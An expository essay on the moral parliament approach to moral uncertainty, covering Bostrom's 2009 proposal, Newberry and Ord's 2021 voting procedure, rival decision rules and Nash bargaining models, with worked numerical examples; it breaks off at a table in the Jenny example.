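# Bostrom's moral parliament, Newberry and Ord's version of it, and its use in AI systems

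## The problem of moral uncertainty and Bostrom's 2009 post

The moral parliament is a proposal in moral philosophy about how to act when you do not know which moral theory is true. You imagine a parliament in which every theory you find at all plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates argue, bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in a few paragraphs in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord later gave it a voting rule in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

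Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know all the facts about the nets and still not know whether she has a duty to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

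A credence is the probability a person gives to a moral theory being true. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if a given theory is true. Some theories assign choiceworthiness a number, at least roughly, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. Others only rank the options. An option is permissible on a theory when no available alternative is more choiceworthy.

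Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that you should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, philosophers returned to the question only towards the end of the twentieth century, and some of them think it is a mistake to ask it. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what you ought to do depends on the true morality and your evidence about ordinary facts, but not on your doubts about morality. Harman argues that if it did depend on those doubts, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, which it isn't. If these philosophers are right, the moral parliament addresses a problem that doesn't exist. But their view doesn't help Alice decide what to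 do, since she can judge what the true morality is only through her own uncertain beliefs. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) call the view "singularly unhelpful" to people in this predicament.

### Three rules and Kira's dinner

If moral doubts do matter, we need a rule for acting on them. There were three main rules before the parliament, and Newberry and Ord compare them using a small example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She takes three forms of utilitarianism seriously. On all of them, the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare counts. On the human view, only people count. On the vertebrate view, pigs count too, but the welfare of clams is negligible. On the third view, all animals count, including clams.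 Kira also has some credence in an absolute prohibition on eating pork.

| View | Kira's credence | What she may order |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 40% | only the pie |
| Vertebrate welfare | 30% | only the linguine |
| All animals | 10% | only the curry |
| No pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the theory in which you have the highest credence. Kira has the most credence in human welfare, at 40%, so she orders the pie. The rule is easy to apply, and you never have to weigh one theory against another. But the result depends on how you count theories. Suppose you are 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own interests. If you divide your 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes your favourite theory. You may then have to do something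 you are 90% sure is wrong, even though you are 90% sure that an available alternative is right.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014), the main defence of the rule, proposes that two theories count as versions of one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues replied with a case in which this principle makes things worse. Tracy is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more, but she does not know how much more. Her credence is split evenly among 98 slightly different versions, at 1% each. Because these versions occasionally disagree, the principle counts them as separate theories. Utilitarianism, with the remaining 2%, therefore determines what she should do, even when all 98 versions agree against it.

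Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, was not persuaded by Tracy. He replied that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, then there is a right way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. But he gave up the rule because of a different case. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and know that a forthcoming paper will shift you to, say, 60–40, but not in which direction. After reading it, you will choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky one worth 5 on the theory you then favour and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option whichever way the paper comes out. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favour it, so before you read the paper this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation holds if the second theory is true.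 Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on either theory, so following the rule is worse on every theory you have any credence in. The argument does not compare the units of one theory with those of another.

Under My Favourite Option, an agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Kira would choose the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible (30% + 20%), compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Splitting utilitarianism into ten versions doesn't change this result, because the probabilities of versions that permit the same act are added together.

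The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If only human welfare counts, Kira's order makes the evening slightly better or worse. On the other views, it may involve killing a creature that matters morally or breaking an absolute prohibition. A case from MacAskill and colleagues isolates this fault better than the dinner does. Someone is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and has three options. The first is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. A careful person takes the third, but its probability of being permissible is zero, so no rule based only on permissibility can select it. My Favourite Theory fails here for the same reason.

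The remaining rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, directly accounts for the stakes. You multiply each theory's score for an option by your credence in the theory, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest sum. The rule follows the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts, and Newberry and Ord treat it as the main rival to the parliament. The dinner example doesn't include numerical scores, so the rule gives no strict verdict, but they find it plausible that it would favour the curry for Kira.

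The choice between the curry and the linguine depends on how much the clams are harmed. If we count the pleasure Kira loses by having curry instead of linguine as one unit, the linguine is better by one unit on the human and vertebrate views, which together have 70% of her credence. The ban on pork doesn't favor either dish. On the all-animals view, which has 10%, the curry is better by *k*, the harm to the clams minus Kira's lost pleasure. The curry is better overall if 0.1*k* is greater than 0.7, or *k* is greater than seven. Anyone who thinks clams can suffer at all seriously will accept that *k* is that large. The pie is easier to rule out, since 60% of her credence is in views on which it is a grave wrong.

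### Fanaticism and the missing common scale

A rule that responds to stakes can give them too much weight. For example, a theory might hold that killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Hardly anyone believes this, but if it were true, the stakes of walking across a lawn would be enormous. Even a tiny credence in the theory, multiplied by those stakes, can outweigh every other theory in the calculation. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a very improbable theory dominates a decision because it claims enormous stakes.

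MacAskill and two colleagues, who defend the rule, test it with the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.99. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If that means the lie scores minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die. Worse, he should presumably also have some tiny credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, and then neither option has a defined score. They reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there might be an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. That is a fair reply, but they admit that nobody has solved it for factual uncertainty.

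The other difficulty comes up even when no theory is extreme. To average two theories' scores, you need an intertheoretic comparison, which means a common scale for both sets of scores. The utilitarian views in Kira's case supplied one because they assign the same value to her own pleasure. Most pairs of theories have no such overlap, and Bostrom's post gives an example of two closely related theories that lack a common scale.

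Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Bostrom imagines an act that adds 5 units to total happiness and takes 2 off the average. Creating a happy person who is less happy than those already alive can do this. If the only person alive has 9 units and the new person has 5, the total rises from 9 to 14 and the average falls from 9 to 7. If *p* is your credence in the total view, and a unit on one theory is worth a unit on the other, the act's expected choiceworthiness is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. But neither theory sets this exchange rate. If the average view's unit counts double, the expected choiceworthiness is 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. So someone with a credence of 35% in the total view should do the act at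 the first exchange rate but not at the second.

A one-for-one exchange rate makes the average view count for almost nothing in a large population. Adding the same person at 5 to a million people at 9 lowers the average by about 0.000004, so adding them is right for anyone whose credence in the total view is above roughly one in a million. Greaves and Ord show that for any fixed exchange rate, and any credence in the total view above zero, adding the person counts as an improvement if the population is large enough. Gustafsson thinks every rate other than one for one is arbitrary and even less plausible.

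MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that many comparisons between theories are meaningful, and that where they are not, one can rescale the theories so that their scores have the same variance. Newberry and Ord object that such methods can conflict with principles of decision theory or make an already laborious rule harder to use. It would be convenient to have a procedure that gives strong reasons more weight without needing an exchange rate between theories.

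### The post

Bostrom opened his 2009 post by remarking that people seem overconfident about their moral beliefs, and asked how someone who admits to being unsure should act. He wrote that putting this uncertainty into expected utility theory won't work, because many moral theories deny that you should always maximise expected utility. He used the case of total and average happiness to show that the difficulty remains even among theories that judge acts by their consequences. Adding theories of duty, contract and virtue makes the problem harder.

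Bostrom's suggestion, which he named the Parliamentary Model, starts with a set of mutually exclusive moral theories and a probability for each. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues. They then vote, believing that a lottery weighted by the votes will settle the matter, and you act on the parliament's decision.

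Bostrom illustrated this with a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly choose whatever satisfies the egoist, but it would make some concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarian. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks (dangers to the survival of humanity) and otherwise live completely selfishly. The utilitarian delegates, with ten seats in a hundred, can get this concession by trading away their influence over how the person spends evenings and holidays, which hardly matters to them, in return for support on the donation.

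Under the older rules My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, the same person would follow egoism and never make the donation. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, the result depends on the exchange rate between the theories. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both, the person should give whenever the gift does others more than ten times as much good as it costs the giver. For someone comfortably off in a world with cheap ways of saving lives, that could take most of their income. Bostrom's parliament gives a result between these extremes, and he presented this as its chief merit. It avoids the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one's current favourite theory dictate everything, but still leaves room for unconventional projects that might do a great deal of good, provided they don't violate what the other major theories treat as central.

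The post gives no way to work out how large the donation in this example would be, or why the bargaining would stop there and not at twice the sum. Bostrom acknowledged that the model was a bit under-determined. He called it "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it literally and exactly correct, only that it seemed to get things roughly right, and he asked readers for improvements. He named specific gaps in a follow-up comment, which a later discussion on the forum LessWrong reproduces under the title *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. He wrote that voting systems have known defects, that he and Ord had not fully specified what would count as blackmail, which the imaginary delegates should not engage in, and that they had not defined who sets the agenda. He thought they could draw on ordinary knowledge of how real parliaments work, for instance that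 a view with more delegates tends, other things equal, to have more influence.

Newberry and Ord date Bostrom's first suggestion of the parliament to 2006, three years before the post, and say that he developed it with Ord. In the post, Bostrom mentioned a paper he and Ord were writing, with arguments against some rival solutions and some tricks that worked in special cases. Beyond those, he said, the parliament was the best they had managed. According to Newberry and Ord, nobody set the idea down in a formal context until their own report, twelve years after the post.

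## Newberry and Ord's 2021 report: how the voting works

Like the three older rules, Newberry and Ord's procedure starts from a decision with a fixed list of options, so they don't have to explain who would call the parliament or set its agenda. The simplest version has a hundred delegates, one for each percentage point of your credence. If your credences include fractions of a percent, you can scale up all the numbers and imagine a larger parliament.

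The delegates negotiate first. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so 30 votes out of 100 give it a 30% chance. Drawing one ballot at random produces the same odds, and voting theorists call that method "random dictator". Newberry and Ord avoid the name because the winning ballot may well be for a compromise that several groups negotiated.

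The delegates bargain and vote believing that a randomly drawn ballot will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins, as in plurality voting. Bostrom introduced this pretence in his post, calling it "an extra trick". It is meant to make majorities bargain. If the delegates knew that plurality voting would decide the outcome, a group with 51 of 100 delegates would win every vote and have no reason to talk to the other 49. If the same group expects a random draw, those 49 delegates control a 49% chance of an outcome it may strongly dislike, so it will make concessions to get them to vote for something better.

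A real lottery would give majorities the same incentive, but sooner or later it would select an option that almost no delegate supported. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. You are 90% sure this would be wrong and 10% sure it would be right, and no compromise is available, so a real lottery gives a 10% chance that you push him. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". If you take the option with the most votes instead, you leave the man alone. Members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery took place, but the delegates don't because they are imaginary and know only what you stipulate.

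### A worked example

Suppose you have 60% credence in a theory T1 and 40% in a theory T2, which score four options as follows.

| Option | Score on T1 (60 delegates) | Score on T2 (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

With D left aside for now, T1's delegates vote for A and win under open plurality voting. If both groups instead expect a lottery and make no deal, A has a 60% chance of winning and B a 40% chance. That lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 to T1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 to T2. C is worth 7 to both, so both groups would rather agree on C.

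They also have to keep the agreement. If everyone else votes for C, a T1 delegate who switches back to A raises A's chance by one percentage point and gains 0.01 × (10 − 7) = 0.03. A T2 delegate gains the same amount by switching back to B. Every delegate has this incentive, so unless promises are binding, they all switch back and A wins by 60 votes to 40.

Even with binding promises, the groups could make other deals. T1's delegates might offer to move only 40 of their votes to C and keep 20 on A, if all of T2's delegates vote for C. That is worth 7.6 to T1 and 5.8 to T2, so both still do better than without a deal. The details don't affect the decision here. As long as A and B both have votes, both groups gain by moving one vote from each to C. When no such moves are left, any deal that both groups prefer to the original lottery gives C at least 60 votes.

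### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord have no numerical scores for Kira's dinner options, so they can't calculate what her parliament would do and instead offer what they call a reasonable assessment. All her delegates except the 40 for human welfare strongly oppose the pork pie. Only the ten all-animals delegates strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead to the same choice.

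This explains which delegates would want a deal, but not what they could offer in return. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the human-welfare delegates can't gain by agreeing to order it instead of holding a lottery in which the other dishes have a chance. If the parliament votes on this dinner alone, the linguine seems at least as likely as the curry. The no-pork delegates don't mind which of the two Kira has, so they could promise their 20 votes to the linguine if enough human-welfare delegates give up the pie. With the 30 vertebrate-welfare votes, the linguine would then have at least 50.

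The case for the curry is stronger if the delegates are also voting on other parts of Kira's life. If the human-welfare delegates give way over dinner, Kira loses only a little pleasure, and the all-animals delegates could support them in return on a question that matters more for people.

### Advantages over the older rules

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament avoids the main objections to each of the older rules. One objection to My Favourite Theory is that its result depends on how you count theories. In the parliament, it shouldn't matter whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or ten versions of it have nine delegates each, provided all ten agree about the choice.

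The proviso matters because the utilitarian vote can split. Suppose each of the ten versions has a slightly different favourite option, and all of them regard the egoist's favourite as terrible. The ten utilitarian options get nine votes each, the egoist option gets ten, and it wins. The utilitarian delegates see no need to unite behind one option because they believe the egoist option has a 10% chance however they divide their votes. A reader raised this kind of vote-splitting in a comment on Bostrom's post, and *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* took up the problem. One reply suggested approval voting, in which delegates can support several options. Another suggested eliminating options in rounds, with the delegates believing that each round is the only one. Either change might work, but both replace the plurality vote that Newberry and Ord use to pick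 the winner.

The objection to My Favourite Option was that it ignores the stakes. Newberry and Ord claim only that the parliament is "somewhat" sensitive to them, and in some cases it isn't sensitive at all. Another comment in the same discussion describes a single vote between two options. The first is vastly worse according to one theory, but very slightly better according to a second theory that you find slightly more probable. With only two options and no other votes to trade, the delegates can't bargain, so the second theory's delegates win by perhaps 51 votes to 49. One participant suggested adding dummy bills that the delegates could trade votes on but nobody would carry out, though that person called the idea "quite ugly". Another suggestion was to have the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up.

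The parliament does better against the objections to maximising expected choiceworthiness. If you multiply all of T2's scores in the table by a thousand, its delegates compare 4,600 with 7,000 instead of 4.6 with 7, but they still want the same deal. A theory therefore gains no seats or bargaining power by assigning enormous stakes to a choice. Doug is 99% sure that he should lie to save ten lives, so his parliament would vote 99 to one for lying.

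The delegates also don't need a common scale, since each compares options only by the scores of their own theory. But they do need those scores, not just a ranking. If a theory only ranks A above C and C above B, its delegates can't tell whether C is better than a 60–40 lottery between A and B. Kaczmarek and colleagues limit their bargaining model to theories that supply this information.

Newberry and Ord also suggest that a parliament may be easier to use than a calculation of expected choiceworthiness, even if the calculation better explains what makes a choice right. The parliament may be easier to picture, but its verdict is open to dispute even in a case as simple as Kira's dinner.

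### The argument from compromise

Newberry and Ord also favour the parliament because it finds compromises. They imagine two options, A and B, and plot them on a graph with one theory's score on each axis. A is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, and B is the reverse. An option that is fairly good on both theories seems better than either extreme. But they say that maximising expected choiceworthiness selects such an option only for a narrow range of credences and exchange rates, and never if it lies below the straight line between A and B.

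The width of the range depends on the compromise. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), gives a case with credences of 51% and 49% in two theories. The first theory scores three options at 10, 9 and −10, and the second scores them at −10, 9 and 10. If the theories share a scale, the first option has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2, while the second option, the compromise, has 9. The compromise has the highest expected choiceworthiness at any credence between 5% and 95%.

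C is a less attractive compromise. With a one-for-one exchange rate, it has the highest expected choiceworthiness only when your credence in T1 is between one third and two thirds. At 70%, A scores 7.3 and C scores 7. A parliament with 70 delegates for T1 and 30 for T2 might still choose C. The lottery is now worth 7.3 to T1's delegates, so they won't agree to put every vote on C. But they would gain from a deal that puts 70 votes on C and 30 on A, which is worth 7.9 to them and 5.2 to T2's delegates. C then wins the plurality vote. If T1's delegates bargain harder and move fewer votes to C, A can win. So Newberry and Ord are right that a parliament can compromise where the rival rule does not, but in this case the compromise depends on the deal.

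Their claim about options below the line is harder to defend. D is below the line because its two scores add up to 10, while the scores at every point on the line from A to B add up to 11. If C is removed, the choice is between A, B and D. A fifty-fifty lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 on each theory, which is better than D on both. So A or B must have a higher expected choiceworthiness than D, whatever your credences and whatever the exchange rate. Newberry and Ord are right that the rival rule never selects D.

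Newberry and Ord say that the parliament "has the tools" to find options of this sort, but they don't test this with their own voting rule. The scores in the table show that the parliament fails too. With 60 and 40 delegates, the lottery is still worth 6.4 to T1 and D is worth only 5, so T1's delegates refuse D. Dividing the seats differently doesn't help, because each group would accept D only if it had fewer than four ninths of the seats, and that can't be true of both. Any lottery between A and B lies on the line between them, so a deal that both groups like at least as much as the lottery must lie on or above that line. A 2014 comment in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* made a similar point about a compromise that each side finds only slightly better than its worst option. With no deal, A wins by 60 votes to 40, and T2's delegates, who had valued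 their position at 4.6, get 1 instead of the 5 that D would have given them.

Delegates who are cautious enough about risk would accept D. Suppose they judge a lottery by the average logarithm of its scores, which gives more weight to the risk of a very low score. T1's delegates then value the 60–40 lottery the same as a certain score of about 4, and T2's the same as a certain score of about 2.5, so both prefer D. If they use square roots instead, which is a milder form of caution, T1's delegates value the lottery at about 5.3 and still refuse D.

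But if the caution belongs to the moral theories, the rival rule can account for it too. Lloyd discusses risk-averse theories and builds the aversion into their scores. If the scores are logarithms and the exchange rate is one-for-one, D has the highest expected choiceworthiness when your credence in T1 is between about 30% and 70%. The parliament has an advantage here only if delegates are more cautious than the theories they represent, and it is hard to see why they should be.

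Delegates might also get D passed by trading votes on other questions. Compared with the lottery, D leaves T1's delegates worse off by 1.4 and T2's better off by 0.4. T2's delegates could make up T1's loss by giving way on another question that matters a lot to T1 and hardly at all to them. But they would do better to ask ten T1 delegates to vote for B in return. That makes the lottery fifty-fifty, which leaves T1 worse off by only 0.9 and T2 better off by 0.9. So trading helps D win only if delegates can't split their votes in this way.

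### Voting cycles and fanaticism

Newberry and Ord raise a serious objection to their own proposal, which is that its choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose you divide your credence equally among three theories that rank the options differently: the first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two thirds of the delegates then vote for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, and the pretended lottery doesn't remove it, because a single vote between two options leaves the delegates nothing to negotiate.

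Someone who follows such a parliament can lose money for nothing. If they have Y, they will pay a little to exchange it for X, then pay again to exchange X for Z, and again to get Y back. My Favourite Option has the same defect. Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't, because it gives each option a single number, and ranking options by those numbers can't produce a cycle.

Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles. They rely on a result about factual uncertainty from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Suppose you are certain to receive something good, and someone repeatedly offers to exchange what you have for something far better but very slightly less likely. If you think each exchange is an improvement, and your preferences are transitive (whenever you prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, you prefer the first to the third),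 you must prefer a minute chance of something enormous to the original certain good. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead calls recklessness. If you refuse one of the exchanges, you give up a vast gain to avoid a trivial risk, which he calls timidity. You can avoid both only by giving up transitivity.

The result still allows an approach to moral uncertainty to avoid both fanaticism and the parliament's cycles by being timid, though timidity has its own drawbacks. My Favourite Theory, for example, isn't fanatical and doesn't produce cycles if the favourite theory has none, but it lets a theory with 51% of your credence overrule one with 49% however much is at stake. Newberry and Ord mention in a footnote that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

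### The older rules as voting systems

The other objection Newberry and Ord raise is that political theory has no standard model for the moral parliament to copy, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness copies the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts. Real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important defect. A complete specification of the moral parliament might therefore be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government. Newberry and Ord regard this as a challenge rather than a decisive objection, but the choice of rules can change the outcome. In the worked example, open plurality voting leads to A and the pretended lottery leads to C.

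Newberry and Ord also describe the older approaches as parliaments with particular voting rules. Under My Favourite Theory, the party with the most delegates decides everything. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which each delegate approves every option that their theory permits. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting, in which each delegate gives every option a score and the highest total wins. In both kinds of voting, the delegates must vote honestly and make no deals. The table applies each system to options A, B and C, with parties of 60 and 40 delegates.

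| Rule | Voting system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides | A |
| My Favourite Option | Approval voting | A, with 60 approvals to B's 40 and C's none |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Range voting | C, with 700 points to A's 640 and B's 460 |
| Newberry and Ord's parliament | Bargaining, then a vote under the pretended lottery | C, if promises are binding |

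Under range voting, each option's total is its expected choiceworthiness multiplied by 100, the number of delegates. The problem of comparing moral theories without a common scale becomes a question of how delegates may score the options. The rules could require all delegates to use one absolute scale, or require each delegate to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

Newberry and Ord accept that one could object that the idea adds little of substance if every rule is a parliament of some kind. They describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions, and hope that results from voting theory will help to compare those solutions.

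With the three older rules, you can work out the answer from your credences and the theories' verdicts or scores, without considering the delegates. With Newberry and Ord's preferred version, which adds bargaining, you also need to know which deal the delegates would make. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that Newberry and Ord don't say which formal model of bargaining would be appropriate. Without one, they have a framework and a voting rule, but not yet a complete theory of what to do. The procedure gives a definite answer when every reasonable deal leads to the same choice, as with A, B and C when the delegates are split 60 to 40. When they are split 70 to 30, the answer depends on how hard T1's delegates bargain.

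## What the report leaves open: how delegates bargain, and over which decisions

Economists have formulas that pick one deal from all those that would benefit both sides. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the standard formula to moral theories. The preprint came out two years before Newberry and Ord's report, but it is still the fullest account of how delegates might bargain, which the report leaves open.

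Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside. In their model the theories themselves are the players, and they can agree on any option or on any lottery between options. The disagreement point is what the players get if they make no deal. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version in which credences count as well. With two theories, you look for the deal that maximises

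(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the value of the deal according to the first theory, d₁ is the value of disagreement according to that theory, and p₁ is your credence in it. Each further theory adds a factor, and every theory must value the deal at least as highly as disagreement.

Like Newberry and Ord's parliament, the model works without a common scale, since rescaling one theory's scores doesn't change which deal has the largest product. Dividing a theory into identical versions doesn't change the result, because the versions' exponents add up to the original theory's. The model covers only theories that handle uncertainty about facts by maximising expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this "a little awkward", but point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

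### One parliament, two disagreement points

The formula settles the case Newberry and Ord's rules left open, in which T1 has 70 delegates and T2 has 30. The options are A (worth 10 to T1 and 1 to T2), B (worth 1 to T1 and 10 to T2) and C (worth 7 to both). If failing to agree leaves the delegates with the lottery they expect, the Nash solution puts 58.5% of the votes on C and the rest on A, so C wins.

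The result is less certain when the delegates split 80 to 20. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't combine their formula with a vote, so this calculation applies their model but isn't one of their results. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 to T1 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 to T2. If a deal puts a share *c* of the votes on C and the rest on A, it is worth 10 − 3*c* to T1 and 1 + 6*c* to T2. Both sides gain from any deal in which *c* is between 30% and 60%.

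With the lottery as the disagreement point, the formula maximises (1.8 − 3*c*)^0.8 × (6*c* − 1.8)^0.2, which gives *c* = 36%, so A wins by 64 votes to 36. If disagreement instead gives each theory its worst outcome, which is worth 1 to either of them, the formula maximises (9 − 3*c*)^0.8 × (6*c*)^0.2. This gives *c* = 60%, so C wins. For these three options, the choice of disagreement point decides the outcome whenever your credence in T1 is between about 74% and 83%.

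In the first of these bargains, T2's delegates negotiate for votes that they think are worth 3.16 to them, up from 2.8 without a deal. But A wins the plurality count, so they get 1. A real lottery would have given their 36% of the votes a 36% chance of winning. Under the plurality count, a minority gains nothing from its concessions unless they give the compromise more votes than the majority's favourite.

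Without the exponents, C still doesn't get enough votes. Kaczmarek and colleagues use that form of the formula, which gives C 45%. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* argued for equal exponents because a lottery already reflects the credences, but later withdrew the argument. If every delegate bargains separately, 80 delegates contribute 80 equal factors to the product, which is the same as an exponent of 80.

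You might instead forbid lotteries and make the delegates agree on A, B or C. Starting from the lottery, they can't agree, since C is worth less than 8.2 to T1 and A is worth less than 2.8 to T2. Starting from the worst outcomes, they always choose C, because A and B each give one theory a gain of zero, which makes the product of the gains zero. They choose C even if you are 99% sure of T1, which seems to give T2 far too much influence.

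### Choosing the disagreement point, and threats

When people or companies bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that there is no such fact about moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically, and propose choosing whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory results. Besides the lottery and the worst outcomes, they suggest doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality. In the 2014 discussion, one participant thought only the lottery fitted Bostrom's description, and another suggested using the life of a typical person who is kind to their family and cheats a little on their taxes.

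Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a reason to be careful with worst outcomes. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans or all sentient creatures matter morally. He has four applications.

| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
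| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so including them shouldn't affect which of the other applications Abdullah funds, but it does if his credence is evenly split. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. With them, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and the solution is to hand out cash, because the animal-friendly theory now has so much to lose from disagreement that its bargaining position is weak. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to count only the worst of the undominated options. An option is undominated if no alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one.

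The same restriction helps with blackmail, which Bostrom wanted to prohibit but hadn't defined. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in a comment on Bostrom's post. Suppose the parliament of 80 and 20 has another option, E, worth −20 to T1 and 9 to T2. T2's delegates prefer B, but they threaten to vote for E if there is no deal. Carrying out the threat would lower the value of having no deal by only 0.2 for T2, but from 8.2 to 4 for T1. If that becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives C 61% of the votes instead of 36%, and C wins, which T1's delegates value slightly less than the original lottery.

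This threat works only if delegates can choose what happens when talks fail, which they can't under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposals. E is no delegate's favourite, so it isn't in the lottery, and B is better than E on both theories, so E doesn't count among the worst outcomes either. Fixing the disagreement point like this seems better than listing forbidden tactics, which clever delegates would get around. One participant in the 2014 discussion proposed having delegates follow a fixed algorithm, or using an algorithm merely inspired by parliaments. The Nash model is close to that proposal.

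### Stakes and fanaticism

The model ignores how large one theory's scores are relative to another's, but it can respond to stakes within a theory. A choice has high stakes if it matters much more than most choices do by that theory's own standard. These stakes can affect the result when delegates have something to trade. With only two options, and each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, they have no effect, because the Nash solution is always a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a probability equal to your credence in that theory.

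Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test for fanaticism with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so if she multiplies even a tiny credence in their sentience by that number, it seems she should devote nearly all her time and money to insect suffering. Under the Nash model, the number of insects makes no difference. If she had 1% credence in the view that insects matter, she would give them 1% of her budget, assuming that each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

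But a very improbable theory can determine the outcome if the other theory's bargaining position is bad enough. Suppose your credences are 99% and 1%, and for the improbable theory, disagreement is exactly as bad as the other theory's favourite option. If, for the probable theory, giving way completely is a loss and disagreement would add a further loss more than 99 times as large, the formula selects the improbable theory's favourite with certainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know whether real cases are like this, since that depends on the disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more confident that bargaining resists fanaticism, because every party must accept the result. Every party must, but one for which disagreement would be bad enough will accept almost anything.

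### One decision or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a bigger problem is which decisions to bargain over together. Suppose Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1m either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people nearby. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. In each cell below, the first score is the utilitarian one.

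| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

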